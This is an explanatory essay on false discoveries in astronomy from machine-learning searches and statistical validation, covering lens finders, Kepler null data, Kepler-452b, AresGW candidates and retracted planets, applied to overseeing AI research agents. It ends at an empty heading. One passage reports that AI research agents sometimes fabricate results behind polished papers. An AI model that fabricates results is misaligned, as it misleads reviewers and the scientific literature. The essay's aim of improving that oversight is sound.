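# Lessons from machine-learning false discoveries in astronomy for overseeing AI-generated science

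## Why searches for rare objects produce false discoveries

Many of the objects astronomers most want to study are rare. They include planets that cross the face of their star, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of other galaxies, stars in the first hours of an explosion and, if any exist, radio signals from another civilisation. Astronomers have to find these in data that contains almost nothing but other things. Over the past decade they have given much of the first sorting to machine learning, meaning programs that derive their rules from examples. These programs have found thousands of promising objects. They have also flagged a great many that turned out to be something else, and some of those passed later checks and were published in journals.

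Astronomy therefore has well-documented examples of automated discoveries that turned out to be false, and of what exposed them. These examples can help people oversee systems built on language models, which now plan analyses, run them and write up the results, often faster than anyone can check the work.

### From an image to a published claim

A strong gravitational lens is a galaxy so massive, and so well aligned with a more distant one, that its gravity bends the distant galaxy's light into arcs or multiple images. In *Searching for strong lensing by late-type galaxies in UNIONS*, Acevedo Barroso, Clément and colleagues (2025) looked for such lenses among disc galaxies that we see edge-on. They started with Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope images of 3,600 square degrees of sky, kept the extended sources in a chosen range of brightness, and cut out a small picture around each, which gave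 them almost seven million pictures.

A neural network then gave every picture a score. The team had trained it on simulated lenses and real pictures of non-lenses, each labelled as one or the other. Such scores usually run from 0 to 1 but are seldom true probabilities. *Learning machine learning* (Vincken, Lines and colleagues, 2026) compared five networks built for the Euclid space telescope's lens search. One rarely gave a score near 1 and was mostly right when it did, while another gave such scores to many lenses but also to a fair number of non-lenses.

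Every signal that scores above a chosen threshold becomes a candidate, meaning that the search has flagged it but nobody has yet confirmed it. A false alarm is a candidate produced by noise, the instrument or the data processing rather than by a real object. "False positive" is the broader term for any candidate that isn't the target, including real objects that resemble it. These lookalikes are a serious problem in lens searches. *Reducing False Positives in Strong-Lens Searches* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists spiral arms, interacting galaxies and compact blue sources, along with curved artefacts left over from processing. The distinction between artefacts and lookalikes matters in practice because a second image from another telescope will usually expose an artefact, whereas a spiral galaxy will appear in both images.

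The next step is vetting, in which software or people test a candidate before accepting it. In the search for edge-on lenses, experts graded each picture A if it showed clear lensing features, B if the object needed more information, C if something other than lensing could explain the picture, and X if there was no lens. Combining the search with some chance finds and a random sample that they inspected by eye, Acevedo Barroso and colleagues ended with 4 edge-on candidates of grade A, 20 of grade B and 58 of grade C.

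They took spectra of two candidates with the Nordic Optical Telescope. A spectrum spreads light out by wavelength, which lets astronomers work out whether an arc lies far behind the galaxy, as lensing requires, or belongs to the galaxy itself. A candidate is confirmed when an independent kind of measurement like this supports it. Most lens candidates are never confirmed. Spectra take a lot of resources to obtain, as Lines, Collett and colleagues (2025) point out in *From simulations to sky*, so the field relies on expert grades instead. Published lens catalogues therefore usually list graded candidates.

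Planet hunters call a candidate "validated" if they calculate that the other explanations for the dip in its star's light are improbable enough, usually below 1%. They list those explanations, such as a pair of background stars eclipsing each other, and work out how probable each one is. Confirming the planet takes further evidence, such as a mass measured from the star's wobble. A validated planet can still be false if the list omits the real cause of the dip or the calculation uses inaccurate numbers.

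### How rarity sets the share of real candidates

Completeness is the share of the real objects in the data that a search finds. Reliability is the share of its accepted candidates that are real. Vincken and colleagues note that computer scientists call these recall and precision. Lens researchers often call reliability "purity".

The false-positive rate is the share of *non-targets* that the classifier flags. People often confuse it with reliability, but a false-positive rate of 1% does not mean that 1% of the candidates are false. The share of false candidates also depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything searched.

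The derivation takes a few lines. Take N objects, of which a fraction b are real targets. The search catches a fraction c of the real ones, which gives N × b × c real candidates. There are N × (1 − b) non-targets, and the search wrongly flags a fraction f of them, which gives N × (1 − b) × f false candidates. Reliability is the real candidates divided by all candidates, and N cancels:

reliability = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

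Lines and colleagues report 497 lenses, counting grades A and B, among 1,086,554 galaxies in an early release of Euclid data, a base rate of close to 500 per million. *Reducing false positives in strong lens detection* (Rezaei, Chegeni and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that catches 88% of lenses at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, one of the best results in the literature.

If that classifier examines a million galaxies, 500 of which are lenses, it finds 440 of the lenses and wrongly flags about 100 of the other 999,500 galaxies. About 440 of its 540 candidates are real, a reliability of 81%. If its false-positive rate were 1 in 100 instead, it would find the same 440 lenses but also flag about 10,000 other galaxies, and its reliability would drop to 4%.

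| Lenses per million | False-positive rate | Real candidates | False candidates | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 440 | 100 | 81% |
| 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 440 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 500 | 1 in 100 | 440 | 10,000 | 4% |
| 33 | 1 in 10,000 | 29 | 100 | 23% |

The last row uses the base rate that Acevedo Barroso and colleagues estimated for edge-on lenses, about 1 in 30,000 sources. When the target is this rare, most of the candidates the excellent classifier flags are false.

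The same arithmetic is easier to do mentally with odds. The odds that a candidate is real equal the odds before the test multiplied by c/f. For lenses, the odds before the test are roughly 1 to 2,000. A classifier with c/f of 8,800 raises them to 4.4 to 1, while one with c/f of 88 raises them only to about 1 to 23. At 88% completeness, most candidates will be real only if fewer than about 1 in 2,300 non-lenses pass.

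Raising the threshold improves reliability but misses more real lenses. On real Euclid images, one network that Lines and colleagues tested had a reliability of 24% when they set the threshold to catch half of the known lenses, and 3% when they lowered it to catch 90%.

### Why a rate from a test set can fail on a real survey

Researchers measure completeness and false-positive rates on a test set, which consists of examples with known answers that they keep out of training. The first problem is that rare objects are much more common in test sets than on the sky. *The Strong Gravitational Lens Finding Challenge* (2018) describes how builders of test sets raise the fraction of lenses to around half, although only about one object in a thousand on the sky is a lens. The test set of Rezaei and colleagues had 48,036 examples of each class. A classifier with 88% completeness and a false-positive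 rate of 1 in 100 would have a reliability of 99% on that set, but 4% on the sky. Readers can easily correct this error if the paper reports completeness and the false-positive rate separately, because they can then calculate reliability with whatever base rate they think is right.

Changes in c and f between the test and the sky are harder to correct for. The network that Lines and colleagues trained on simulations recovered up to 92% of simulated lenses with no false positives. On real images, as noted above, the same network reached 24% reliability at 50% completeness. The simulations were made carefully, by adding artificial arcs to real Euclid images of galaxies, but a network can pick up small statistical quirks in the arcs that people would not notice and that real lenses lack. The non-lenses also differed, because the training set had a higher proportion of spirals and ring galaxies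 than the telescope's images do. Labels may explain some of this very large gap, since a simulated lens is known to be a lens, while a "real" one is an object that experts graded A or B.

Solving the formula for the false-positive rate shows that the real-image results imply a rate of about 1 in 1,400 at 50% completeness and about 1 in 80 at 90%, so the "1 in 100" row of the table is realistic. Li and colleagues measured similar rates on real candidates from the Kilo-Degree Survey, a ground-based imaging survey. At 90% completeness, their two best single networks had false-positive rates of 1.6% and 2%. Combining seven networks, weighted so that a high score from one outlier could not get a candidate accepted, lowered the rate to 0.7%.

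These false-positive rates are also uncertain because they rest on very few errors. The simulation-trained network made no mistakes on its held-out set, which contained about 1,000 non-lenses. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 false candidates per million galaxies. The figure of 1 in 10,000 from Rezaei and colleagues is based on five false positives among 48,036 non-lenses. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of five runs from about 1.6 to 11.7, so counting error alone could put the 81% in the table anywhere from 64% to 93%.

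A trial by Rezaei and colleagues on real data suggests that 81% is optimistic. They ran the method on 126,000 massive red galaxies from the Kilo-Degree Survey, and it flagged 347. At the test set's false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 13 of those should be false. If one galaxy in a thousand is a lens, a figure they quote, the sample holds about 126 lenses and the method should catch about 111. That leaves more than 200 candidates unexplained. Lenses may be three times as common among these galaxies, since massive galaxies make better lenses, or the false-positive rate on the real survey may be nearly twenty times what the test set gave. Visual inspection could decide between the two, but they left it for later work.

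### Cheap candidates, costly tests

A list that is 4% reliable is still useful if the next test is accurate and takes little effort. Suppose an inspector passes 90% of the real lenses on it and 1% of the false candidates. Then 396 lenses and about 100 false candidates remain, and reliability is back at 80%. But the false candidates are the galaxies that look most like lenses, not a random sample, so the inspector may pass more than 1% of them. If 20% pass, 2,000 remain and reliability is about 17%. A second check is useful to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first.

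People seem to make different errors from networks when searching for gravitational lenses. In *Euclid* (2024), a test of lens-finding networks on early images from the Euclid telescope, the best network produced about nine false positives for every true lens, but experts could recognise them quickly. In larger searches, there are too few experts to check every candidate. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) had 68 million galaxies to sort, of which lens researchers could plausibly grade about 10,000. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100 would have produced 680,000 false candidates.

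The same imbalance arises when AI research agents produce whole scientific claims. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) defines an agent as a large language model that calls tools, such as a code interpreter, and acts on their output. An AI research agent is a system built on such a model that plans analyses, runs them and writes up the results with little human direction. Unlike the lens classifiers, which apply one fixed procedure to every image, an AI research agent chooses the data, the method and the question, and delivers an argument with a conclusion.

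By late 2026 astronomers have agents for most stages of their work. *MAASAI* (2026) presents one such system and surveys several others. AI Cosmologist divides planning, coding, literature search and interpretation among specialised agents. AstroGenesis proposes research ideas and combines literature search, data analysis and physical modelling for blazars, galaxies whose central black hole drives a jet almost straight at Earth. *Expediting Astronomical Discovery with AI Agents*, by Ting, reports that Mephisto fits models to galaxy spectra from start to finish, but that reading charts is still a bottleneck for agents. In China the StarWhisper agents plan observations based on scientific priorities, the weather and the state of the telescope. They have flagged eight very early supernova candidates and triggered follow-up observations of two, according to *AI“仰望星空” 从算数据走向参与观测* (Lu, 2026). Many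 astronomers use general-purpose agents such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex to write code, draft telescope proposals and work on problems.

AI-generated papers are already straining the people who check them. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol 2026) describes a New York University lecture during which an agent system called Denario generated complete papers on screen, some silly and some plausible. Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the American Astronomical Society's journals, told Sokol that submissions had surged since language models became popular and that reviewers had become harder to find. *Agentic research is oxymoronic* (Hogg 2026) predicts that substantial distrust of the literature will follow. That may be too pessimistic, since the outcome depends on what checks journals and readers adopt, but agents do sometimes fabricate results, and a polished paper gives little sign of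 it.

An agent's claim is a candidate in the sense defined above, so the reliability formula applies to it, but the inputs are much harder to get. Lens hunters know how many galaxies they searched and can estimate how many lenses to expect. A reader of an agent's paper usually doesn't know how many analyses the agent tried before the one it wrote up, or how often claims of that type are true. Writing the paper may have taken an hour, while testing it properly may take nights on a telescope or weeks of a specialist's time. Reviewers with only enough time and money to test a few such claims need to know which of the astronomers' checks carry over and in what order to apply them.

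## Measuring false alarms with null data and planted signals

The lens-finding networks did worse on the sky than on their test sets partly because the test sets differed from the real observations. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by testing a search on the survey's own data. Null data are real observations altered so that no real signal can remain but most of the noise does. Any candidate the search finds in them is a false alarm. In an injection test, researchers plant artificial signals in the real data to measure the search's completeness, which is the fraction of those signals it recovers.

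NASA's Kepler space telescope is a well-documented example of both. From 2009 to 2013, it measured the brightness of about 200,000 stars every half hour. A planet that passes in front of its star dims it slightly once per orbit, so software looked for dips that repeat at regular intervals. It flagged a signal if there were at least three dips and their combined strength was at least 7.1 times the noise. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team turned these signals into the mission's final catalogue, Data Release 25, and measured its errors.

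The threshold of 7.1 came from a theoretical calculation in 2002, which predicted that noise of the expected kind would cross it less than once in the whole mission, according to *Re-Evaluating Small Long-Period Confirmed Planets From Kepler* (Burke, Mullally and colleagues, 2019). The final search returned 32,534 signals, of which the catalogue accepts 4,034 as planet candidates. Many of the others are variable stars or pairs of stars that eclipse each other. But most signals with periods of more than about 200 days came from the telescope itself. Temperature changes caused faint ripples in the electronics, which tended to recur with Kepler's 372-day orbit of the Sun. Cosmic rays hit the detector and made single pixels lose sensitivity. Since a long-period planet shows only three or four dips in four years, a few unrelated faults could happen to be evenly spaced and look like a planet.

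### Sorting signals with the Robovetter

Thompson and colleagues vetted the signals with a program called the Robovetter, which puts each one through a fixed series of tests. Experts designed most of its rules, and machine learning supplies a few of the measurements. The program checks whether the dips have the shape of a transit and whether the star also dims at another point in the orbit, as a pair of eclipsing stars would. It also checks whether the dimming comes from a neighbouring star, and whether another object in the field has the same period and timing. It rejects any signal that fails even one test.

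The Robovetter also examines dips one at a time and discards those that resemble known faults. It rejects the signal if fewer than three dips remain. Under this rule, it rejected Kepler-62f, which earlier work had confirmed as a planet. Kepler recorded four of the planet's transits, but one fell at the edge of a gap in the data and another coincided with suspicious dips in the light of other stars. In all, the Robovetter rejected 44 of 2,279 confirmed planets, most of them wrongly.

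The team accepted such losses because full automation let them treat real and artificial signals identically. Null data only measure the errors of steps applied to them. If someone had afterwards removed unconvincing real signals by eye, the false-alarm rate from the null data would no longer have described the catalogue. Likewise, a null test of an AI research agent would require rerunning the agent's whole procedure on the altered data.

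### Three altered versions of the data

For the injection test, the team planted an artificial transit signal on each of 146,294 stars and ran the search and the Robovetter as usual. The Robovetter accepted 85.2% of the planted signals that the search had detected. The test covers only the kinds of signal that someone thought to plant, and these all repeated at regular intervals. The 85.2% therefore doesn't account for planets that orbit two stars, which transit at irregular times. The catalogue contains none of the confirmed planets of this kind.

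The first kind of null data came from turning the light curves, the records of each star's brightness over time, upside down. Transit dips become bumps, which the search ignores. Noise that rises as often as it falls still produces dips, so inversion imitates the electronic ripples well, including the pile-up of false alarms near 372 days. It does not imitate cosmic-ray damage, because a damaged pixel drops suddenly and recovers slowly, and the inverted version is a sudden jump that does not look like a transit. Inversion also yields only one null data set, because a curve can be turned upside down in only one way.

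The team made the second kind by scrambling the order of the data. They cut the observations into four one-year blocks and put the blocks in reverse order. The dips of a long-period planet remain but no longer recur at regular intervals. Unrelated faults can still line up by chance, about as often as in the original order. But scrambling produces too few false alarms near 372 days because the ripples are less likely to line up at exactly one Kepler year.

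Neither method removes every real object. The edges of an inverted eclipse can look like dips, for example, and a planet with a ten-day orbit still transits regularly within each scrambled block. The team therefore dropped signals on stars with known eclipsing companions or possible planets. That left 28,735 false alarms, 14,953 from inversion and 13,782 from scrambling. Their periods were distributed much like those of the real data, but in some period ranges the share of signals failing a particular Robovetter test differed by as much as 40% between the null and real data.

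### Calculating reliability from what was rejected

Let E be the share of simulated false alarms that the Robovetter rejects, and suppose it rejects the same share of the real ones. If it rejected R signals in the real data, there must have been R/E false alarms to begin with, and R(1 − E)/E of them got through. Dividing by the number of accepted candidates, C, gives the share of the catalogue that is false:

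reliability = 1 − (R/C) × (1 − E)/E

Unlike the formula for lenses, this one needs no base rate, because the rejected signals show how many false alarms there were. The formula counts every rejected signal as a false alarm, which is a simplification, since some are eclipsing stars and a few are planets.

For the whole catalogue, R is 32,534 − 4,034, or 28,500. The Robovetter accepted 119 of the 28,735 simulated false alarms, so E is 99.6%. About 119 of the 4,034 candidates in the real catalogue should therefore be false alarms, which gives a reliability of 97%.

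Reliability is much lower for weak signals with long periods, which is where a planet like Earth would appear. For periods between 200 and 500 days and strengths below 10, *Kepler's Earth-like Planets Should Not Be Confirmed Without Independent Detection* (Mullally, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) reports 3,341 signals, of which the Robovetter rejected 3,274 and accepted 67. Thompson and colleagues put E at 98.8% in this range, so about 3,274 × 0.012/0.988 ≈ 40 of the 67 candidates should be false. That makes the reliability about 40%, close to the 37% that Thompson and colleagues report.

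Small changes in E have a large effect on reliability in this range. When Thompson and colleagues measured E with scrambled data alone, it was 99.1% and the reliability was 51%. With inverted data alone, E was 98.5% and the reliability was 24%. They think the truth probably lies between the two. Mullally and colleagues used an E of 98.3% and calculated a reliability of 16%.

Null data also allow a direct comparison between classifiers. In 2018 Shallue and Vanderburg announced two planets, Kepler-90i and Kepler-80g, found with the help of a neural network. They also ran the network on inverted signals, and Burke and colleagues note that it accepted four times as many as the Robovetter did. That difference would matter a great deal for a planet with only four transits, but it casts little doubt on these two. Both have periods of about 14 days and so transited more than a hundred times, and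 Burke and colleagues found no significant contamination among such signals.

As with the lens networks, a stricter Robovetter gives a catalogue with fewer false alarms but loses more real objects. To measure how close each decision was, the team made small random changes to the Robovetter's measurements 10,000 times and recorded how often each signal passed. Among weak, long-period signals, accepting only those that passed more than 60% of the time raised reliability from 37% to 85% but lowered completeness from about 74% to just over 50%.

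The better setting depends on what the catalogue is for. Someone choosing one planet to study with an expensive telescope wants reliability, while someone counting planets can tolerate false alarms if the null data show how many to subtract. The subtraction can be large. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) estimates the number of planets with a size and period within 20% of Earth's per Sun-like or slightly cooler star. The estimate is 0.034 without correcting for reliability and 0.015 with the correction.

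### Tuning and grading on the same null data

Thompson and colleagues also used the null data to help set the Robovetter's thresholds. An automatic search, run from 2,000 random starting points, looked for thresholds that accepted as many planted transits and rejected as many simulated false alarms as possible. The team then adjusted the best result by hand, using lists of confirmed planets and known false positives. Afterwards they measured E on the same simulated false alarms.

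This risks making E too high, because a threshold can end up just strict enough to exclude the particular false alarms in the null data while excluding a smaller share of new ones. Even a small effect can matter. The Robovetter accepted about 55 of the 4,544 simulated false alarms in the weak, long-period range. If it would have accepted 65 from an equally large fresh set, the reliability would be about 29% instead of 40%.

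Some fresh null data exist, because the Kepler team made two more scrambled versions, with different orderings, after finishing the catalogue analysis. Burke and colleagues later counted the false planet candidates in each version among a sample of well-behaved stars. They found 6 in the version the team had used for tuning, and 11 and 18 in the two new ones, even after removing three unconvincing candidates by eye from each new version and none from the tuning version.

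One would expect this pattern if the thresholds fitted the first version too closely, but it isn't proof. If all three versions had the same underlying rate, the first would still get 6 or fewer of the 35 about 3% of the time. The new orderings may also line up more faults. Even so, the pattern is a good reason to hold some null data back from tuning and use it only for the final evaluation.

### Kepler-452b

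In 2015 Jenkins, Twicken and colleagues announced the planet Kepler-452b in *Discovery and Validation of Kepler-452b*. It appeared to be 1.6 times as wide as Earth, on a 385-day orbit around a star much like the Sun. They calculated a 99.76% probability that it was a planet, above the 99% needed for validation. The calculation compared a planet with various arrangements of eclipsing stars, but left out the possibility that the telescope itself had produced the dips in the star's brightness. Kepler recorded only four dips, and in the final data their combined strength was 7.6, barely over the detection threshold.

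Mullally and colleagues argued that this omission was fatal to the claim. In one figure they set the four dips of Kepler-452b beside those of a false alarm from the inverted data, without saying which was which until the end of the paper. The two are very hard to tell apart by eye. They then used the null data to estimate how likely such a signal is to be real. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison signals.

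| Signals compared with Kepler-452b | Share of candidates that are real |
|---|---|
| All weak signals with periods of 200–500 days | 16% |
| The same, around Sun-like and similar stars only | about 50% |
| The same, leaving out periods of 360–380 days | 54% |
| Around Sun-like and similar stars, with a Robovetter score at least as high as Kepler-452b's | 92% |

The last row is the fairest comparison because it uses the most information about the signal. It is also the least certain, because it rests on nine candidates and a single extra false alarm in the simulations would have changed the result by 8 percentage points. Even if the 92% figure is accurate, it leaves eight times as much doubt as the 99% standard allows.

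More null data of the same kind would help only slowly. For nine candidates to be 99% reliable, the expected number of false ones among them must be below 0.09. To be 95% confident of that, researchers would need to find no false candidates of this quality in about 33 null versions of the survey, each with as many false alarms as the real one. Kepler had four, because running the full search on each took a long time. Researchers would also have to trust that the null data imitated every relevant fault, and adding more versions would not show that it did.

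Burke and colleagues repeated the analysis for other small planets with long periods, using all four null data sets. They estimated how common false alarms and candidates were at each combination of signal strength and number of transits. For Kepler-452b, the odds that the signal was a false alarm rather than a planet were 0.86 to 1. If those are the only two possibilities, the chance that it is a planet is 1/1.86, or 54%.

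Kepler-186f, an Earth-sized planet around a small, cool star, also fell short of 99%. The odds of a false alarm were 0.54 to 1 based on its signal alone. But its star has several other planet candidates, and candidates that share a star are much more likely than lone ones to be real, so Burke and colleagues divided the odds by 14. This raised the probability of a planet to 96%.

Five more planets were borderline: Kepler-441b, 443b, 1178b, 1633b and 1653b. Signal strength depends on how the data are processed. Between the last two Kepler releases, which used the same observations, the strength of a typical signal changed by about 0.8 even after Burke and colleagues allowed for an overall shift. With the strengths from the earlier release, Kepler-186f would have passed the 99% test and Kepler-441b would have failed it. The team concluded that a lone planet with fewer than ten transits needs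 a strength of at least 9 to be safe from false alarms, and about 10.5 to be safe from processing changes as well.

Burke and colleagues still thought most of the planets probably existed, but wanted them to go back to being candidates until someone saw a transit with another instrument. Kepler-452b's transits are too rare, long and shallow for telescopes on the ground to detect. The team considered the Hubble Space Telescope the best option and estimated that it could measure each transit with about twice Kepler's signal-to-noise ratio.

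In September 2026 the NASA Exoplanet Archive's *Kepler-452 Overview* still listed Kepler-452b as confirmed, although it gave the planet's status from Kepler data alone as "candidate". After the Mullally paper, the archive said it would keep the planet "until a more definitive refutation is published", as quoted in Scientific American's *Study Casts Doubt on Existence of a Potential "Earth 2.0"*. According to the archive's page *Targets Excluded from the Archive*, two other planets that a Kepler working group judged to be false positives also remain confirmed because nobody has published a peer-reviewed refutation.

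The two sides disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Mullally and colleagues hold that whoever claims a planet must rule out the alternatives, and that a planet loses its confirmation once the evidence no longer rules them out. The archive wants evidence that the planet is false before withdrawing confirmation. For a signal this weak, such evidence may never come without a new observation. A reader who sees "confirmed" in the table will not learn that the original 99.76% no longer holds.

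### Shifting one detector against another

Gravitational-wave astronomers can make null data far more easily. Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time, and most of those detected so far came from pairs of merging black holes. The LIGO observatory has two detectors in the United States, at Hanford and Livingston. A wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between them, so a real signal should appear in both within that time, while most bursts of noise affect only one.

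To make null data, researchers shift one detector's recording by more than the time a wave takes to travel between detectors, then run the search again. A wave that hit both detectors no longer lines up in the two recordings, so any match is accidental. Each new shift produces another set of accidental matches, so a few months of recordings can yield many years of null data. The method misses false alarms from disturbances that reach both sites at once, because the shift separates those too. A real wave in one detector can also match noise in the other, so researchers usually remove known waves first.

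*New Gravitational Wave Discoveries Enabled by Machine Learning* (Koloniari, Koursoumpa and colleagues, 2024) used time shifts to evaluate AresGW, a neural network. Many searches examine each detector separately and then look for matches, but AresGW takes one second of data from both LIGO detectors together and gives it a single score. The team trained it on simulated black-hole mergers added to real noise, then ran it on 6.7 months of data from LIGO's third observing run, in 2019 and 2020. It recovered 34 of the 43 published mergers in the range of masses it was trained for and produced eight new candidates.

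The team estimated the false-alarm rate for each score from shifted data equivalent to ten years of observing. Noise should produce something at least as convincing as the best new candidate, GW190511_125545, about once in four years. For the weakest new candidate by this measure, the rate is 49 times a year, or about 27 times in the data the team searched. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because all the noise came from the first half of the run, when the detectors were noisier.

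Koloniari and colleagues also gave each candidate a probability of being a real astronomical event, and these look more favourable. Three candidates have probabilities of 0.99 or above, and the other five are between 0.50 and 0.72. The eight probabilities add up to 5.94, so by the team's own estimate about two of the candidates are false. But the team calculated these probabilities using a different measure of the noise, taken from the real, unshifted data after removing the published events and their own eight candidates. If some of those candidates are noise, removing them makes noise look rarer at the scores where they lie, so the probabilities come out too high.

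AresGW also has both of the problems that came up with Kepler. The team set its filters by trial and error and trained the network on noise from the same 81 days of recordings as the shifted null data. They shuffled part of the training noise between the detectors to reduce its overlap with the data they searched, but the network may still have been trained on some of the noise in the null data. They also inspected plots of the promising signals and kept only those with the rising "chirp" of a merger. The false-alarm rates from the shifted data do not account for this inspection, so they do not describe the final list of eight. The inspection may well have removed many false alarms, but these rates do not show how many.

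A black-hole merger happens once, so no one can observe it again as Hubble might observe Kepler-452b. The main further check is for other groups to search the same recordings with different methods. LIGO and its partner observatories had already published a list of 1,201 weak signals from the first half of the run, including some that noise would imitate as often as twice a day. Seven of the eight AresGW candidates date from that half, and only one of them is on the list. This counts against the other six, though not heavily, because some searches require a minimum strength in each detector and could miss a real event that is faint in one of them. GW190511_125545, for example, was clear at Livingston but very faint at Hanford. However, such a faint trace at Hanford also provides little independent support for the signal at Livingston.

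Searches can produce very different false-alarm rates even for signals that astronomers regard as secure. For GW190828_065509, the published rate is about one in 29,000 years, but AresGW gave a rate of 91 a year and a 22% probability that the event was real. A false-alarm rate describes how one search responds to a signal, so the poor score from AresGW does not refute that merger, and good scores do not confirm the eight new candidates.

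## Planets that were validated and then withdrawn

Kepler-452b is in doubt because its four dips may not have an astronomical origin. Astronomers have withdrawn other planets whose dips were certainly real but were caused by one star passing in front of another. For each of these, a calculation had put the chance of anything but a planet below 1%. Later work identified the incorrect number or assumption in most cases.

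### How vespa weighs rival explanations

Before Kepler, astronomers confirmed a candidate planet by measuring its mass from the star's wobble. Most Kepler candidates are too small, and their stars too faint, for this measurement, so astronomers used statistical validation instead. In *False Positive Probabilities for All Kepler Objects of Interest*, Morton, Bryson and colleagues (2016) applied it to nearly the whole Kepler catalogue at once, using a program called vespa. They calculated a false-positive probability for 7,056 signals and announced 1,284 new planets, more than doubling the number of confirmed Kepler planets.

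Vespa simulates each possible explanation for a dip in a star's brightness. People wrote the list of explanations, and the program does not use machine learning. A planet may be crossing the target star. The target may be one of two stars that eclipse each other, or it may belong to a triple system in which the other two stars eclipse each other. The dip may also come from an unrelated eclipsing pair almost exactly behind or in front of the target.

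The program describes the observed dip by its depth, its duration and the slope of its sides. For each explanation, it simulates a large population of systems consistent with what astronomers know about the star, and works out how often they produce a dip of that shape. This is the fit. The prior is how common such systems are in the first place. Each explanation's weight is its prior times its fit, and its probability is its share of the total:

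probability of an explanation = (its prior × its fit) / (sum of prior × fit over all explanations)

Suppose that planets crossing their star are 20 times as common as eclipsing pairs, and produce a dip of the observed shape 10 times as often. The eclipsing pair then has 1/200 of the planet's weight. If a background pair has another 1/500, the two alternatives make up 0.7% of the total, which is below the 1% threshold, so the candidate is validated. But if another explanation with 1/50 of the planet's weight was left off the list, the true false-positive probability is 2.6%, while the program still reports 0.7%.

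Morton and colleagues tried to guard against missing explanations by adding two artificial ones. One accounts for dips that are more box-shaped than any simulated planet's, and the other for dips that last longer than 99% of simulated planets' dips. Neither helps when the missing explanation produces a dip just like a planet's.

The paper also states the conditions under which its results hold. Vespa cannot identify signals that come from the instrument, so the team validated only signals with a strength above 10. They also required a probability of more than 99% that the dip came from the target star. They assumed that all the light of any blended star fell inside the aperture, the patch of pixels that the telescope adds up for each target. They noted that an error in the star's properties would matter little unless the program failed to identify an evolved star, one that has swollen late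 in its life.

With a 1% threshold, up to about 13 of the 1,284 planets could be false even if every probability was accurate, so a few withdrawals do not show that the method failed. Withdrawals are more worrying if they share a cause that the calculation got wrong, because the stated false-positive probabilities are then too low for every other planet with the same problem.

### What exposed the false planets

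NASA later used the Kepler telescope for a second mission, K2, which observed a series of fields for about 80 days each. In 2017 Cabrera and colleagues showed that three validated K2 planets, K2-78b, K2-82b and K2-92b, were eclipsing pairs of background stars. Sharp ground-based images had shown no such stars near the targets, but the images covered less sky than the aperture used to measure each target's brightness, and the eclipsing pairs lay in the part they missed. The validation had therefore underestimated the area where a background pair could be. Cabrera and colleagues found the mistake in K2's own data by measuring how the centre of the light shifted during the dips in brightness.

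In the same year Shporer and colleagues measured the wobble of three other stars, K2-51, K2-67 and K2-76, and found that the validated planets around them were small stars, with about a tenth to a sixth of the Sun's mass. Validation considers eclipsing stars, but the smallest stars are about as wide as Jupiter and can produce nearly the same dip as a giant planet. When both explanations fit equally well, validation can choose between them only by using its priors, and analyzing the light curve more carefully won't correct a wrong prior.

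Niraula, Shporer and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Kepler Transiting Systems*, checked the Kepler planets against better measurements of their stars. This matters because a dip gives only the ratio of two sizes:

depth of the dip ≈ (radius of the object / radius of the star)²

If a star is twice as wide as the catalogue says, the object passing in front of it is also twice as wide as calculated. In 2018 the European satellite Gaia provided much better distances to the stars, which led to new estimates of their sizes. For about 3.5% of the stars with confirmed Kepler planets, the old and new radii differ by more than a factor of two. Most stars more than about 4,000 light years away turned out to be larger than the original catalogue listed, because it had underestimated their distances. After the revision, four planets seemed suspiciously large.

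| Object | Star's radius in 2016 (Suns) | Revised | Object's radius in 2016 (Jupiters) | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler-854b | 1.25 | 2.56 | 1.50 | 3.01 |
| Kepler-840b | 1.06 | 1.73 | 1.52 | 2.50 |
| Kepler-699b | 0.78 | 1.71 | about 1.2 | 2.76 |
| Kepler-747b | 0.78 | 3.20 | about 0.4 | 1.84 |

Intense starlight can inflate a giant planet, but Kepler-854b would be unusually large even among the most strongly heated ones. Kepler-699b is nearly as large and receives much less light. Niraula and colleagues concluded that Kepler-854b, 840b and 699b are stars. They considered Kepler-747b doubtful because it is too large for the light it receives, but not large enough to rule out a planet on size alone.

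Kepler-854 and Kepler-747 look like the exception that Morton and colleagues had described, in which the program misclassifies an evolved star as an ordinary one. Morton and colleagues also warned that of 730 Kepler signals from stars more than twice as wide as the Sun, the archive already listed 502 as false positives.

Some of these errors could also be caught without Gaia. Kepler-854b orbits its star every 2.1 days, close enough for its gravity to stretch the star slightly. The stretched star looks brighter from the side than from the end, so its light rises and falls twice per orbit. For a planet, this effect usually stays below 200 parts per million. Niraula and colleagues measured about 3,500, which implies a mass of roughly 100 or 240 times Jupiter's, depending on which estimate of the star's mass they used. Either mass is too large for a planet. Kepler had recorded this variation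 from the start, but the original vetting did not test for it.

Kepler-840b appears to give off its own light. The system dims by about 1,060 parts per million when the object passes behind its star. The radius of the orbit is about 36 times the radius of the object. If the light were reflected starlight, the object's reflectivity would be the fractional dimming multiplied by the square of that ratio, which is 1.37, compared with about 0.1 for hot giant planets. The calculation uses only numbers from the light curve, so the error in the star's radius does not affect it. Anyone with the Kepler data could have done it before Gaia's measurements came out.

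These four cases are not an estimate of how many false planets remain, because Niraula and colleagues followed up only the objects whose revised sizes were most extreme. An object whose estimated width was revised from half of Jupiter's to equal Jupiter's would still look like a planet.

### Classifiers that learned from validated planets

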